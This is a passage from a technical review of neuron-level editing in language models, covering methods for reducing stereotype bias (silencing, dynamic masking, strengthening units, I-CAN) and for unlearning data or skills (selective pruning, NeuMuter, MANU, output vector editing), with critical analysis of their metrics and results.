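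Yu and Ananiadou studied only bias between men and women, in five models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. Their ability tests were not designed to check whether the edited model still uses gender correctly when a text states it, for example by calling a king "he".

### What a better ICAT can hide

In Yu and Ananiadou's experiments on Llama-7B, the edit with the highest ICAT also ruined the model. They seem to use the more lenient version of the LMS, under which choosing at random gets an ICAT of about 67, well above the unedited model's 58.5. Edits based on the unfiltered ranking gave scores of 70.4 on Llama and 68.2 on Vicuna, about as expected for models that had lost most of their ability to tell the options apart.

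ICAT can also hide bias in a model that works well, because the SS is an average. Suppose a test has equal numbers of items on gender, profession, race and religion, and the model prefers the stereotype on 70%, 60%, 40% and 30% of them, respectively. The SS is then 50, and with an LMS of 95 the ICAT is also 95, even though the model usually prefers the stereotype on gender items and usually prefers the opposite on religion items. Within a single category, an SS of 50 could also average out a strong stereotype about one group and the reverse about another.

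The SS also doesn't measure how strong each preference is. A model that gives the stereotype 51% and the anti-stereotype 49% on every item has an SS of 100 and an ICAT of 0. A model that gives the stereotype 99% on half the items and 1% on the other half has an SS of 50.

An edit can therefore change many more answers than the change in score suggests. Bias Neuron Suppression lowered RoBERTa's SS by about five points. This could mean that 5% of items switched from the stereotype to the anti-stereotype, or that 20% switched that way and 15% switched the other way. Separate scores for each group and counts of the items that changed in each direction would distinguish these cases.

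### Masking during a conversation

Permanently zeroing a unit disables it in every context, including those where it does something useful. In *Fairness Evaluation and Inference Level Mitigation in LLMs*, Nadeem, Dras and Naseem (2025) propose masking units only as strongly as the conversation requires. Their method uses a language model to judge how biased each reply is, then uses integrated gradients to identify the feed-forward units responsible for the bias. It distinguishes units that matter in the current turn from those that carry bias over from earlier turns.

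During a conversation, the method multiplies the activations of the selected units by a gate:

gate = σ(S + 0.8 × C)

Here σ(z) is 1/(1 + e^(−z)), S is the bias of the current turn, and C measures how far biased activations persist across turns. The printed formula works in the wrong direction. If S and C are both 0, the gate is 0.5, which halves the units' output in a harmless conversation. If both are 1, the gate is 0.86, so the units are stronger when there is more bias. The paper describes the opposite behavior and mentions thresholds that are missing from the formula, so the experiments presumably used a different rule. It is also unclear how S could be computed during a live conversation, since the judge runs only in advance.

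The next table gives the percentage of biased responses on BBQ for two 7-billion-parameter models. Static pruning is the method of Yang and colleagues.

| Category | Mistral: no edit | Static | Dynamic | DeepSeek: no edit | Static | Dynamic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 34.8 | 25.4 | 19.6 | 26.5 | 22.1 | 16.3 |
| Disability | 27.6 | 27.9 | 22.8 | 33.8 | 24.8 | 18.9 |
| Race | 45.9 | 35.6 | 28.7 | 39.2 | 31.9 | 19.7 |
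| Appearance | 33.2 | 24.3 | 20.9 | 36.8 | 36.1 | 27.6 |
| Gender | 42.8 | 21.5 | 26.4 | 40.9 | 42.6 | 24.1 |
| Religion | 53.1 | 32.7 | 21.2 | 33.7 | 44.5 | 21.8 |

Dynamic masking did better in eleven of the twelve comparisons, with gender in Mistral as the exception. Static pruning increased religious bias in DeepSeek by almost 11 points. Dynamic masking also raised Mistral's share of biased responses, from 22.5% to 29.4%, in one set of multi-turn conversations that contained attempts to get around the model's safeguards.

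Static pruning also harmed answer quality more than dynamic masking did. On scales from 0 to 1, it scored 0.61 for knowledge, 0.65 for coherence and 0.60 for faithfulness to the facts, compared with 0.93, 0.90 and 0.88 for dynamic masking. According to Nadeem and colleagues, statically pruned models gave shorter, vaguer and sometimes irrelevant answers even to neutral questions. This comparison doesn't include the unedited model, so it can't show how much either method reduced quality. *Knowing Bias, Doing Better* also describes suppression as brittle and liable to harm general ability, and strengthens units instead.

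GPT-3.5-Turbo was the main judge both for finding units and for scoring the results. An edit could therefore improve the score by removing only the bias that GPT-3.5-Turbo detects, leaving subtler bias in place. Two people checked a fifth of the samples, and their agreement with each other was good (0.71 for conversations, where 1 is perfect).

Besides the categories in the table, the researchers tested nationality and political leaning. They ran the political tests in English and five languages of Pakistan. The largest improvement was in Pashto, where Mistral's share of biased responses fell from 75.8% to 31.0%. The researchers did not report separate results for sexual orientation or socioeconomic status. In a limited test on a 24-billion-parameter Mistral model, bias about age, gender and appearance also fell.

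### Units for feminine, masculine and neutral wording

The gender studies above compare only men and women. *Neuron-Level Interventions for Gendered and Gender-Neutral Generation in Language Models* (You, Nikeghbal and Diesner, 2026) adds neutral wording, such as "they" or "firefighter". The researchers collected sentences of all three kinds and looked for units that respond mainly to one kind. A unit qualified if its average activation was higher on that kind and it was active more often, by margins fixed in advance.

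To test the units, the researchers asked Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B to rewrite sentences in a feminine, masculine or neutral form. For a feminine rewrite, they silenced the masculine and neutral units and left the feminine ones active. They then counted the words of each kind. If they had found the right units, feminine words should become more common, or at least no rarer, and masculine and neutral words should become less common.

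The table gives the change in each kind of word, in percentage points of all words, on the larger of their two datasets.

| Model | Requested form | Masculine words | Feminine words | Neutral words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | Feminine | −0.33 | +0.89 | −0.04 |
| Llama | Masculine | +0.33 | −0.65 | −0.10 |
| Llama | Neutral | −0.02 | 0.00 | −0.31 |
| Qwen | Feminine | −0.04 | +0.17 | −0.09 |
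| Qwen | Masculine | +0.02 | −0.03 | −0.03 |
| Qwen | Neutral | −0.03 | −0.01 | +0.22 |

Across both datasets, the results moved in the intended direction in all eight tests with a feminine or masculine target, but in only one of the four neutral tests. Most of the changes were tiny. An increase of 0.17 points means one extra feminine word in about 590 words. On the smaller dataset, lowering one selection threshold from 0.7 to 0.5 turned a gain of 0.07 points in feminine words into a loss of 0.07, so effects of this size may be noise.

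Human ratings were more favourable. Two annotators judged that 85.4% and 86.9% of ordinary rewrites had the requested form, and 99.0% and 94.4% of those made with masking. One annotator judged that masking preserved the meaning slightly more often, but the other judged that the share of rewrites preserving it fell from 93.4% to 85.9%.

This experiment measures control over wording, not stereotyping. A model could produce a feminine sentence whenever asked and still describe a nurse as a woman when the prompt doesn't specify a gender. You et al. did not test for this, and they studied only gender.

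On the larger dataset, 47.3% of their units in Llama and 78.4% in Qwen were in the first six layers, while both Liu and colleagues and Gamboa and colleagues found most bias units near the output. The choice of score probably explains much of this difference, since activation scores don't measure a unit's effect on the answer. A gradient score seems more useful for reducing stereotypes, as it was in all three of Gamboa and colleagues' models.

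## Language models: strengthening units that counter stereotypes

A language model can produce a stereotype that it would label as biased if asked. Some researchers therefore strengthen units that seem to help the model recognise or avoid bias, instead of silencing the units behind stereotyped answers as earlier methods do. They hope to reduce stereotyping without losing the other functions of those units.

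### Know-Bias Neuron Enhancement

*Knowing Bias, Doing Better*, released in January 2026, uses short yes/no questions about bias to find units. The first of three types asks, for example, whether race influences problem-solving skills, and the expected answer is no. The second asks whether believing that one race is better at problem-solving is a form of racial bias, and the third asks whether the model thinks such a belief is biased. The expected answer to both is yes. The researchers wrote each type of question for five topics, such as problem-solving and leadership, and for gender, race and religion, which gave 45 questions. None of them names a particular group.

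Know-Bias Neuron Enhancement uses integrated gradients to score how much each feed-forward unit contributes to the probability of the expected answer to each question. A unit passes a question if its score is more than 10% of the highest score in the model. For example, if the highest score is 0.6, the threshold is 0.06, so a unit with an activation of 2 and an average gradient of 0.05 passes with a score of 2 × 0.05 = 0.1. The method selects units that pass at least 10% of the 15 questions on gender, race or religion, which means at least two questions. For Llama-3.1-8B, the researchers lowered the required share of questions to 5%, so passing one was enough.

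While the model runs, the method multiplies the activations of all selected units by a constant. The constant was 2 for Llama-3.2-3B (384 units) and Llama-3.1-8B (138 units), and 3.5 for Qwen-3-4B (723 units). Finding the units took less than 30 minutes.

It is important to choose units by their effect on the model's answers, because strengthening a unit that merely responds to bias can increase the bias. Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) tested the effect of strengthening sparse-autoencoder latents in Claude 3 Sonnet. Raising a latent that was active in discussions of gender bias from the lowest to the highest moderate setting increased the model's gender bias score on BBQ by 10%. Strengthening a latent for "multiple perspectives" lowered the age bias score by 17%.

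The Know-Bias score could also pick out units that make "yes" more likely whatever the question, because the expected answer is "yes" for ten of every 15 questions. Units found with yes/no questions on an unrelated subject would be a useful control.

The table shows ICAT on the version of StereoSet whose continuations are full sentences. "Silencing" is the method of Yang and colleagues, with a separate edit for each kind of bias. General ability is average accuracy on four tests of science and common sense. For silencing, it is also averaged over the three edits.

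| Model | Edit | Gender | Race | Religion | General ability (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | None | 70.0 | 74.9 | 62.0 | 58.5 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Silencing | 76.4 | 72.6 | 64.5 | 57.1 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Strengthening | 85.9 | 80.8 | 72.0 | 60.0 |
| Qwen-3-4B | None | 73.5 | 74.4 | 74.5 | 87.0 |
| Qwen-3-4B | Silencing | 73.6 | 74.5 | 74.3 | 82.0 |
| Qwen-3-4B | Strengthening | 83.0 | 72.1 | 71.1 | 84.6 |
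| Llama-3.1-8B | None | 54.1 | 78.3 | 82.2 | 66.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Silencing | 54.8 | 79.4 | 79.9 | 62.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Strengthening | 61.8 | 88.2 | 91.3 | 63.7 |

Strengthening gave a higher ICAT than silencing in seven of nine comparisons, and it preserved general ability better on average. But it lowered Qwen's ICAT for race and religion. Asking the model to reconsider its answer sometimes reduced bias more. For gender in Llama-3.1-8B, this gave an ICAT of 74.1 but lowered general ability to 55.0%.

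The BBQ results are less convincing. Bias scores on ambiguous questions moved closer to zero in every case, but most were already small. For gender in Llama-3.2-3B, the score went from −0.7% to −0.2%, each with a margin of error of about 0.7 points. All the original scores for gender and race were negative, which on BBQ's usual scale means the models already leaned against stereotypes.

The scores for disambiguated questions are hard to interpret. A model that answers these questions correctly should score near 0, because the correct answer fits the stereotype about half the time. Unedited Qwen scored −0.95 for gender, which would mean only about 3% of its answers naming a person fitted the stereotype. The researchers may have calculated this score differently.

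### Effects on other stereotypes

If the selected units represent general knowledge about bias, strengthening them should also affect stereotypes that the questions didn't mention. To test this, the researchers used only three questions, all about race and problem-solving, to select units, and then examined StereoSet items about other racial stereotypes. The table gives the probabilities, in per cent, for three examples.

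| Group | Stereotyped continuation | Stereotype, before → after | Alternative, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eritrean men | Looking for a car to steal | 11.4 → 49.7 | 84.2 → 49.7 |
| African people | Most people at a meeting are black | 95.4 → 50.1 | 4.2 → 49.8 |
| Saudi Arabian people | Dark skin and a turban | 89.4 → 46.9 | 10.6 → 53.1 |

Two of the stereotypes became much less likely, but the one about car theft became more than four times as likely. The edit moved both continuations towards 50%, which counts as ideal on StereoSet, but someone reading the model's output would see the theft stereotype more often. Three examples also can't show how often the edit helps.

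A broader test on Llama-3.2-3B used questions about one dimension (gender, race or religion) to find units, then measured ICAT on all three dimensions. The last row shows the effect of strengthening 384 random units.

| Source of the units | Gender | Race | Religion |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 70.0 | 74.9 | 62.0 |
| Gender questions | 84.0 | 78.4 | 68.8 |
| Race questions | 85.5 | 82.3 | 67.8 |
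| Religion questions | 83.5 | 78.3 | 68.4 |
| Random units | 71.1 | 76.0 | 67.6 |

The results for gender strongly suggest transfer, because units found with questions about race or religion worked about as well as units found with questions about gender. For race, units from the other dimensions were only about two points better than random ones. For religion, there is almost no evidence of transfer, because random units produced most of the gain. The religion test also has only 78 items, so a few changed answers could produce differences of this size.

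Some of the transfer probably comes from units that all three sets share. Strengthening only those units gave an ICAT of 79.4 for gender and 81.9 for race.

### I-CAN: learning from the model's own answers

I-CAN, which Zhang and colleagues first released in May 2026, compares questions a model answered with a stereotype to questions it answered without one. Its units are columns of the query, key and value matrices in the attention blocks, whereas most other methods edit feed-forward units. Queries and keys determine how strongly each token draws on other tokens, and values determine what information it receives from them.

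A unit's response to a question is the distance that the layer's output moves when the unit is zeroed. I-CAN looks for units whose responses are similar for questions with the same outcome and different for questions with opposite outcomes. For one question, let W be the average distance between the unit's response and its responses to other questions with the same outcome. Let B be the average distance to its responses to questions with the opposite outcome. The published formula simplifies to

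score = log(1 + e^((B − W)/τ))

where τ controls how much a given difference matters. I-CAN averages this over both sets of questions and selects the units with the lowest scores.

As printed, the formula ranks the wrong units first. With τ = 0.5, a unit with W = 0.1 and B = 0.6 separates the outcomes well and scores 1.31. A unit with W = B doesn't separate them at all, but it ranks ahead because its score is lower, at 0.69. Swapping B and W would lower the first unit's score to 0.31 and put it ahead, which matches the paper's description, so the experiments presumably used the swapped version.

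To test whether the selected units matter, Zhang and colleagues zeroed them and measured accuracy on ambiguous BBQ questions, where the correct answer is "can't answer". They compared I-CAN with four other ways of choosing units: at random, by largest weights (norm), by largest responses to biased questions, and by largest average difference between outcomes. The random units matched I-CAN's in layer and type of matrix. The first two columns of figures are averages over six social categories.

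| Units zeroed | Mistral-7B (%) | Llama-3-8B (%) | Llama-3.1-8B, age only (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.9 | 66.6 | 58.4 |
| Random | 63.0 | 59.9 | 62.5 |
| Largest norm | 60.9 | 34.9 | 15.2 |
| Most active | 12.2 | 12.0 | 42.2 |
| Largest difference | 7.0 | 8.2 | 15.5 |
| I-CAN | 4.7 | 2.3 | 5.4 |

I-CAN's units had the largest effect, but on Mistral, choosing units by the difference between outcomes worked nearly as well and caused a slightly larger loss for age and sexual orientation. Requiring consistent responses within each outcome therefore seems to add to the effect, but most of it comes from comparing successes with failures.

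The paper describes more than 95% of the responses as biased. This overstates what the test measured, because a wrong answer can name either person and may go against the stereotype. Accuracy fell far below the 33% expected from guessing, so the models had almost stopped choosing "can't answer". The units might help a model detect that a question lacks information, whether or not it involves a stereotype.

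The same explanation could account for the transfer between categories, since "can't answer" is the correct answer in every category. Zeroing the units found for any one category lowered accuracy in all the others, sometimes by more than in the original category. Units from one category could also strongly affect a second category whose own units did not strongly affect the first. Ambiguous questions about objects instead of people would help distinguish a general ability to withhold judgement from a specific ability to resist stereotypes.

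### From finding the units to strengthening them

Zeroing units shows that a model depends on them, but not that strengthening them will help. An earlier version of the I-CAN paper tested this by multiplying the weights of units found with a similar method. Using the same factor for all of them raised Mistral's accuracy on ambiguous questions only from 65.7% to 67.0%. A finer adjustment raised it to 75.3%, and another raised Llama-3's accuracy from 58.2% to 85.7%.

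The current version trains the selected units instead. I-CAN-Tune takes one pass through a set of BBQ training questions and updates only those units, which make up less than 2% of the model's parameters. Using the same questions, Zhang and colleagues compared it with LoRA, a common form of fine-tuning that trains small matrices added to the model. They also tried prompting the model to avoid stereotypes.

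LoRA lowered scores on open-ended fairness questions by between 1.4% and 4.5%, depending on the model. The prompt lowered Mistral's score by 15.9% when the input also contained an attempt to bypass the model's safeguards. The researchers report that I-CAN-Tune generalised better to such tests and preserved general ability. However, I-CAN-Tune's learning rate was five times LoRA's, so the choice of units was not the only difference. Training the same number of random units at the same rate would isolate the effect of choosing specific units.

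### Is strengthening safer than silencing?

Strengthening a mixed unit changes its useful functions without deleting them. Doubling an activation of 3 changes it by 3, as much as setting it to zero does, and multiplying it by 3.5, as in Qwen, changes it by 7.5. However, a strengthened unit still carries information. If its activation is 1 for one feature and 3 for another, doubling gives 2 and 6, which later layers can distinguish, while zeroing makes them identical. Strengthening also increases the unit's unrelated effects, which may be why Know-Bias lowered general ability by between two and three points in two of its three main models.

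A strengthened model might also choose "can't answer" too often. A model that always chooses it gets every ambiguous BBQ question right and has a bias score of zero. Zhang and colleagues check for this with disambiguated questions, where "can't answer" is wrong. *Knowing Bias, Doing Better* gives BBQ bias scores but not accuracy, and its general ability tests don't offer "can't answer" as an option, so its results don't show whether the edited models avoided answering.

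Another risk is over-correction, where a model ignores differences between groups that are relevant to the question. For example, the compulsory military draft in the United States applies to men but not women. Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, built eight sets of questions to test this. Half the questions in each set call for distinguishing between groups and half for treating them the same. Some sets test facts and others rest on value judgements, which users can choose to leave out. The two scores are

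DiffAware = A/N and CtxtAware = A/(A + E)

where N is the number of questions that call for a distinction, A is the number of those answered correctly, and E is the number of equal-treatment questions on which the model wrongly singles out a group. Random guessing gives about 33% on both.

Prompting models to be unbiased lowered DiffAware in nearly every test. For instance, a model correctly answered that women were overrepresented in an occupation, but after being prompted to be unbiased, it answered that neither sex was.

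Know-Bias did not have this effect on the one set of questions its developers tried, using Llama-3.2-3B. DiffAware rose from 24.1% to 32.7%, and CtxtAware from 23.2% to 47.4%. With 1,000 questions of each kind, these scores imply that the model wrongly singled out a group about 800 times before the edit and 360 times after it. Even after the edit, though, DiffAware was no better than guessing. The questions ask which of two assumptions about people would be more harmful, which is close to the subject of the questions used to find the units, so questions about law or occupational statistics would be a harder test of over-correction.

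Some evidence suggests that recognising relevant differences and treating groups equally depend on different units. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?*, told models which of these principles applied to a scenario, then told them the opposite, and selected the units whose activations changed most. Zeroing the units linked to difference lowered DiffAware by 17.1% on average, while zeroing those linked to equal treatment lowered accuracy on equal-treatment questions by 34.9%.

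Some of these units may respond only to the wording of the instruction. But Zhang and colleagues found that the equal-treatment units were more active when models answered without any instruction, and they argue that models use equal treatment as a shortcut. If so, strengthening those units could make a model more likely to ignore relevant differences.

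## Unlearning: removing chosen data or abilities through units

Researchers also zero or scale units to remove training data or abilities from a model. If an edited model no longer outputs a phone number, the edit may have erased the number, or it may only have hidden it, so that another prompt or a little more training brings it back. Most studies test the edited model's outputs, and these tests often can't distinguish erased information from hidden information.

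### Selective pruning

Selective pruning, which Pochinkov and Schoots first presented in 2023, set the pattern for later methods. It divides each unit's importance on the forget set by its importance on the retain set plus a small constant, ε:

score = I_forget/(I_retain + ε)

Pochinkov and Schoots tried four measures of a unit's importance: how often its activation is above zero, and the activation's average size, root mean square and standard deviation. The average size worked most reliably. The method then removes the highest-scoring units in steps.

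A ratio can give high scores to units that hardly matter. Suppose one unit has an average activation of 0.02 on code and 0.001 on other text, and another has 3 and 0.5. If ε is negligible, the first scores 20 and the second 6, although removing the second would probably harm coding ability far more. Raising ε to 0.01 changes the scores to 1.8 and 5.9.

Removing about 80% of the largest OPT model's accuracy on code also removed 20% of its accuracy on general text. Some abilities were easier to separate than others. The ability to recognise birds could be separated well from the ability to recognise other objects, but it was harder to separate Python from other programming languages than to separate code from ordinary text.

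Pochinkov and Schoots also compared feed-forward units with attention units, which are entries in the output of an attention head. The table gives the largest difference that pruning produced between the drop in accuracy on code and the drop on general text.

| Model | Feed-forward units | Attention units |
|---|---|---|
| OPT-1.3B | 59.6 | 28.4 |
| RoBERTa-355M | 58.3 | 41.5 |
| Galactica-1.3B | 52.4 | 41.7 |
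| Pythia-1.4B | 46.2 | 46.6 |

Feed-forward units separated the two abilities better in every model except Pythia. Dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, might explain the exception, because Pythia is the only one of the four models trained without it. But the models also differ in other ways, such as their training data, so this explanation is a guess.

For image classifiers, unlearning can be compared with retraining. The next table shows the results of removing the class "rocket" from a network that recognises 100 kinds of object. The last column gives the success rate of a membership inference attack, which tries to tell from a model's outputs whether an image was in its training data.

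| Model | Accuracy on other classes (%) | Accuracy on rockets (%) | Attack success (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 89.8 | 93.9 | 98.6 |
| Retrained without rockets | 90.1 | 0.0 | 3.2 |
| Selective pruning | 89.4 | 0.0 | 3.8 |
| Selective synaptic dampening | 88.9 | 0.0 | 0.8 |

The target accuracy here is 0%, because a network that has never seen the label "rocket" would not learn to predict it. The target for the attack is 3.2%, and selective pruning came closest. Selective pruning did slightly worse on mushrooms, where 3.0% accuracy remained and the attack succeeded on 2.8% of images, compared with 0.7% after retraining. The retraining figures come from Foster and colleagues, so small differences may reflect the setup.

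Selective pruning can damage general ability. Li, Sun and Weng (2025), in *Effective Skill Unlearning through Intervention and Abstention*, tried it on four Gemma and Llama models. Pruning removed maths and preserved coding, but when they tried the reverse, the models produced nonsense after losing only 0.01% of their units. Li and colleagues suspect that the two skills share units. The retain set may also have contributed, because maths problems alone might not protect units that a model needs for ordinary language. Pochinkov and Schoots used general text instead.

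### Private and memorised text

DEPN, which Wu and colleagues introduced in 2023, targets private details such as names and phone numbers. It uses integrated gradients to find the feed-forward units that contribute most to the private tokens, then sets those units' activations to zero.

*SIMU* (Agarwal, Pamnani and Hakkani-Tur, 2025) adapts this score to models that generate text, but fine-tunes the selected units instead of zeroing them. Its score for a unit is approximately L(a) − L(0), where a is the unit's activation and L is the loss on an answer from the forget set. The sign seems to be wrong. If zeroing a unit raises the loss from 0.5 to 2, the unit helps the model recall the answer, but its score is −1.5, and the published rule selects units with high positive scores. The experiments may have used the opposite sign.

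Agarwal and colleagues tested the method on TOFU, a set of questions about invented authors, and compared it with the same fine-tuning applied to all weights. With restricted updates, Llama-2-7B correctly answered more of the retain set (78.0%, compared with 72.3%) but also more of the forget set (20.0%, compared with 10.3%). On OLMo-1B, the restricted version forgot more and retained slightly less. Selecting units therefore changed the balance between forgetting and retaining without clearly improving both. Both versions allowed the attention layers to change.

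NeuMuter, from Hou, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Decoupling Memories, Muting Neurons*, learns how far to turn down each unit. It gives every feed-forward unit a multiplier between 0 and 1 and trains only these multipliers, to minimise

−(loss on the forget set) + λ × (change on altered copies) + η × (share of units masked)

where λ and η set the weight of the last two terms. To make the altered copies, a second language model replaces some of the words in each text. "Maria lives at 12 Elm Street" might become "Maria works at 12 Oak Street". Masking a unit that the model needs for English in general would affect both sentences and raise the second term, so training tends to leave such units alone. This also means the method needs no retain set. At the end, about 1% of the units keep their reduced multipliers and the rest return to 1.

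Hou and colleagues tested NeuMuter on texts that GPT-Neo models had memorised. In the model with 2.7 billion parameters, NeuMuter lowered average accuracy on language tasks by only 0.1%. Removing 256 texts from the 1.3-billion-parameter version lowered accuracy on classification tasks by 1.01%. Zeroing units chosen by integrated gradients, as DEPN does, damaged that smaller model more than any other method in the comparison.

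The mask may still select many units that don't matter. In the 1.3-billion-parameter model, it selected more units in the early layers than in the later ones, but applying it to the first ten layers lowered the model's accuracy at predicting the memorised texts by only 2.26%, while the later layers accounted for a drop of 55.03%. Masking only eight layers worked about as well as masking all of them.

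Raising the loss on a text can also go too far, since a model that never saw the text would still predict many of its common words. TOFU allows researchers to check for this because its authors are fictional. A model knows nothing about them before fine-tuning, so researchers can fine-tune one copy on all the authors and another without the forget set. NeuMuter's results were close to those of the second copy when the forget set contained 1%, 5% or 10% of the authors. The benchmark measures closeness by the p-value of a statistical test. A high value means that the test found no clear difference between the two models, though they may still differ.

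### Models that read images and text

A model that accepts images can recall the same information about a person from either a photograph or a name. Unlearning methods that train only on questions with photographs often leave the model able to answer the same questions from text alone. Liu, Dou and colleagues (2025) try to prevent this with a method called MANU, described in *Modality-Aware Neuron Pruning for Unlearning in Multimodal Large Language Models*.

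MANU adds up four measures of importance. With M as a unit's average absolute activation on questions with images and T as its average on text-only questions, the first is

|M − T|/(M + T + ε)

Two other measures have a similar form, but one uses how often the unit is active and the other uses its squared activations. The fourth measures how much the activations vary within each kind of question. As in selective pruning, MANU then divides a unit's total on the forget set by its total on the retain set and zeroes the highest-scoring units.

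The first three measures find units that respond differently to the two kinds of question, which may not be the units that hold the information. A unit with an average of 3 on both kinds scores 0 on the first measure, while one with averages of 0.3 and 0.1 scores 0.5. A unit that stores a person's address and responds equally to their name and photograph would therefore score low on these measures. The fourth measure could make up for this. It has no upper limit, while the others can't exceed 1, so it probably dominates the total when activations are large. MANU would then work much like selective pruning with a different measure of importance.

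The researchers tested MANU on LLaVA-1.5-7B and Idefics2-8B, using invented profiles with photographs. They report that MANU ranked first or second among the methods they compared and lowered accuracy on the forget set by similar amounts with and without images. Gradient ascent, which trains a model to do worse on the forget set, sometimes removed more of the targeted knowledge but damaged the models' other knowledge.

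### Removing a skill by adjusting activations

Li and colleagues designed two methods that leave the weights unchanged. The first, Neuron Adjust, works on the value that enters a unit's activation function. It records the mean and standard deviation of this value on the forget set (μf and σf) and on the retain set (μr and σr). While the model runs, it checks whether the current value v is more typical of the forget set. If so, it usually replaces v with

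v′ = μr − σr × (v − μf)/σf

Suppose the forget set has a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 1, and the retain set has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5. A value of 4 is one standard deviation above the forget mean. Neuron Adjust replaces it with 0.5, which is one standard deviation below the retain mean. The researchers deliberately put the new value on the opposite side of the mean as an extra penalty on the skill.

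Neuron Adjust reduced maths or coding ability with little effect on general knowledge, but languages were harder to separate. Removing English, Spanish or Hindi worked well, while removing German, Chinese, Vietnamese or Arabic also considerably impaired ability in at least one other language. The method treats units separately, so it can't use the patterns that several units form together.

Their second method, Key Space Detection, does use these patterns. It draws a box around the activations that the forget set produces in a layer, extending a chosen number of standard deviations from each unit's mean. If a new query's activations fall inside the box, the model stops and returns a fixed message that the query is not valid. In the last layer of Llama-3-8B, a box of between 15 and 20 standard deviations contained all the maths queries and none of the coding queries. On most tasks, this method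 cut performance on the unwanted skill by more than 80% and on other skills by less than 10%. However, the model still has the unwanted skill, because the method only detects and blocks queries that call for it.

### Output Vector Editing

Zeroing a mixed unit also removes anything useful it contributes. In *Output Vector Editing for Memorization Mitigation in Large Language Models*, Hakimi, Lei and colleagues (2026) instead change the unit's output vector, which determines what the unit adds to the residual stream. The change stops the unit from promoting one particular token and, ideally, leaves its effect on all other tokens unchanged.

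To stop a model from continuing a known passage, the method chooses a position in the passage and finds units that contribute to the next token there. Let p be the amount that a unit's output vector adds to that token's score per point of activation. If the activation is positive, the method sets a target of −20 × |p| for the new value of p. It then calculates the change to the vector that comes closest to this target without affecting the scores of other tokens.

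The vector has far fewer entries than the vocabulary has tokens, so an exact solution is usually impossible, and the edit achieves a fraction c of the requested change. If the activation is 2 and p is 0.5, the unit adds 1 to the token's score. The requested change in p is −10.5. If c is 0.2, p falls by 2.1 to −1.6, and the unit subtracts 3.2 from the score. If c is 0.03, p falls only to 0.185, and the unit still adds 0.37. The edit reverses a unit's effect only when c is above 1/21, or about 0.048.

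This fraction depends on the token, so the choice of position matters. When Hakimi and colleagues edited a single position per passage, all 28 passages with a typical c below 0.05 remained recoverable, compared with 43% of those with a c of at least 0.2. The full method therefore selects positions expected to give the most suppression for the smallest change in weights, and edits them one at a time, up to a limit of 5 or 20 vector updates per passage.

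The main tests used 634 passages that OLMo-7B could reproduce closely from their opening words. The researchers counted a passage as recoverable if any of 21 attempts, using several ways of choosing the next token, produced a close match to the original 20 tokens. They measured side effects at three levels:

1. Other texts in which the correct next token is one of those the edit suppressed. The score is the share of correct predictions that become wrong.
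2. Random texts, where they measured how much the probabilities of all possible next tokens changed.
3. General ability, measured by how well the model predicts Wikipedia articles and by its accuracy on three question-answering and reasoning tests.

Each edit in the table starts from the original model. REVS, an earlier method that also edits output vectors, makes an average of 376 updates per passage. "Zeroing" sets the vectors selected by the five-update version to zero.

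| Method | Recoverable passages (%) | Wrong on suppressed tokens (%) | Change on random texts (KL × 1,000) | Largest fall on a test (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zeroing | 71.9 | 4.7 | 1.50 | 0.38 |
| Output Vector Editing, 5 updates | 24.5 | 19.3 | 0.43 | 0.34 |
| Output Vector Editing, 20 updates | 2.1 | 53.3 | 2.32 | 0.55 |
| REVS | 32.0 | 4.1 | 0.08 | 0.20 |

Tests of general ability show almost no harm from any of these edits. But with 20 updates, the model got more than half of its previously correct predictions wrong when the right answer was a suppressed token. An edit that stops a model from reciting a passage about a lighthouse might also make it avoid the word "lighthouse" elsewhere.

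The five-update version suppressed far more passages than zeroing and changed random texts less, which supports editing vectors instead of removing units. However, its side effects were more concentrated on the suppressed tokens, whose predictions it damaged about four times as much as zeroing did. It probably suppressed more passages partly because it pushes against a token, whereas zeroing only removes support for it.

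The number of attempts also affects the comparison with REVS. With a single attempt that always takes the most likely token, REVS left 12.6% of passages recoverable and the five-update version left 14.5%. With 21 attempts, REVS left more passages recoverable than the five-update version. On a sample of 100 passages, increasing the number of attempts to 76 raised recovery from 28% to 42% for REVS and from 25% to 29% for the five-update version.

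Someone responding to many deletion requests would have to keep the earlier edits in place, so the researchers tested editing 100 passages in sequence, in three different orders. The table shows the average increase in perplexity on Wikipedia articles, from an original value of 16.59. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model chooses between, so lower is better. The first row is an average over separate single edits.

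| Passages edited | Output Vector Editing, 5 updates | Output Vector Editing, 20 updates | REVS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.02 | +0.09 | +0.03 |
| 10 | +0.27 | +0.88 | +0.01 |
| 25 | +0.93 | +2.26 | +0.59 |
| 50 | +1.30 | +3.21 | +0.98 |
| 100 | +52.88 | +255.17 | +2.10 |

The damage grew slowly up to 50 passages and then sharply. After 100, the five-update version left 3.7% of passages recoverable, compared with 26.0% for REVS, but its accuracy on factual questions had fallen by 15.3 points. With five updates per passage, editing the same passages in two different orders increased perplexity by 1.51 in one case and 107.65 in the other. Although the method made fewer updates than REVS, it changed the weights about four times as much in total.

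The advantage over REVS did not carry over to other models. On Llama-2-7B, five updates left 57.7% of passages recoverable and REVS left 14.0%, though REVS lowered accuracy on the three general tests by 4 to 9 points. On OLMo-1B, five updates left 90.2% recoverable and REVS left 36.1%.

### Reserving units for memorised examples

Another approach is to decide before training where memorised information should go. Maini, Mozer and colleagues (2023), in *Can Neural Network Memorization Be Localized?*, trained image classifiers on data with 10% false labels, which a network can learn only by memorising the images. On average, the researchers had to zero 5.1 units to change the prediction for a mislabelled image and 15.7 for a correctly labelled one. The units were spread over many layers, not concentrated in the last few.

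These results led the researchers to example-tied dropout. In each layer, some units are always active. Each training image also gets a small, fixed selection of the remaining units, which are active only when the network trains on images assigned to them. The shared units are meant to learn general features, and the reserved ones to memorise. After training, the researchers switch off all the reserved units.

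The table shows accuracy before and after this step. For mislabelled images, "accuracy" means giving the false label.

| Dataset | Mislabelled training images (%) | Clean training images (%) | Test images (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 100 → 0.1 | 100 → 99.2 | 99.0 → 99.3 |
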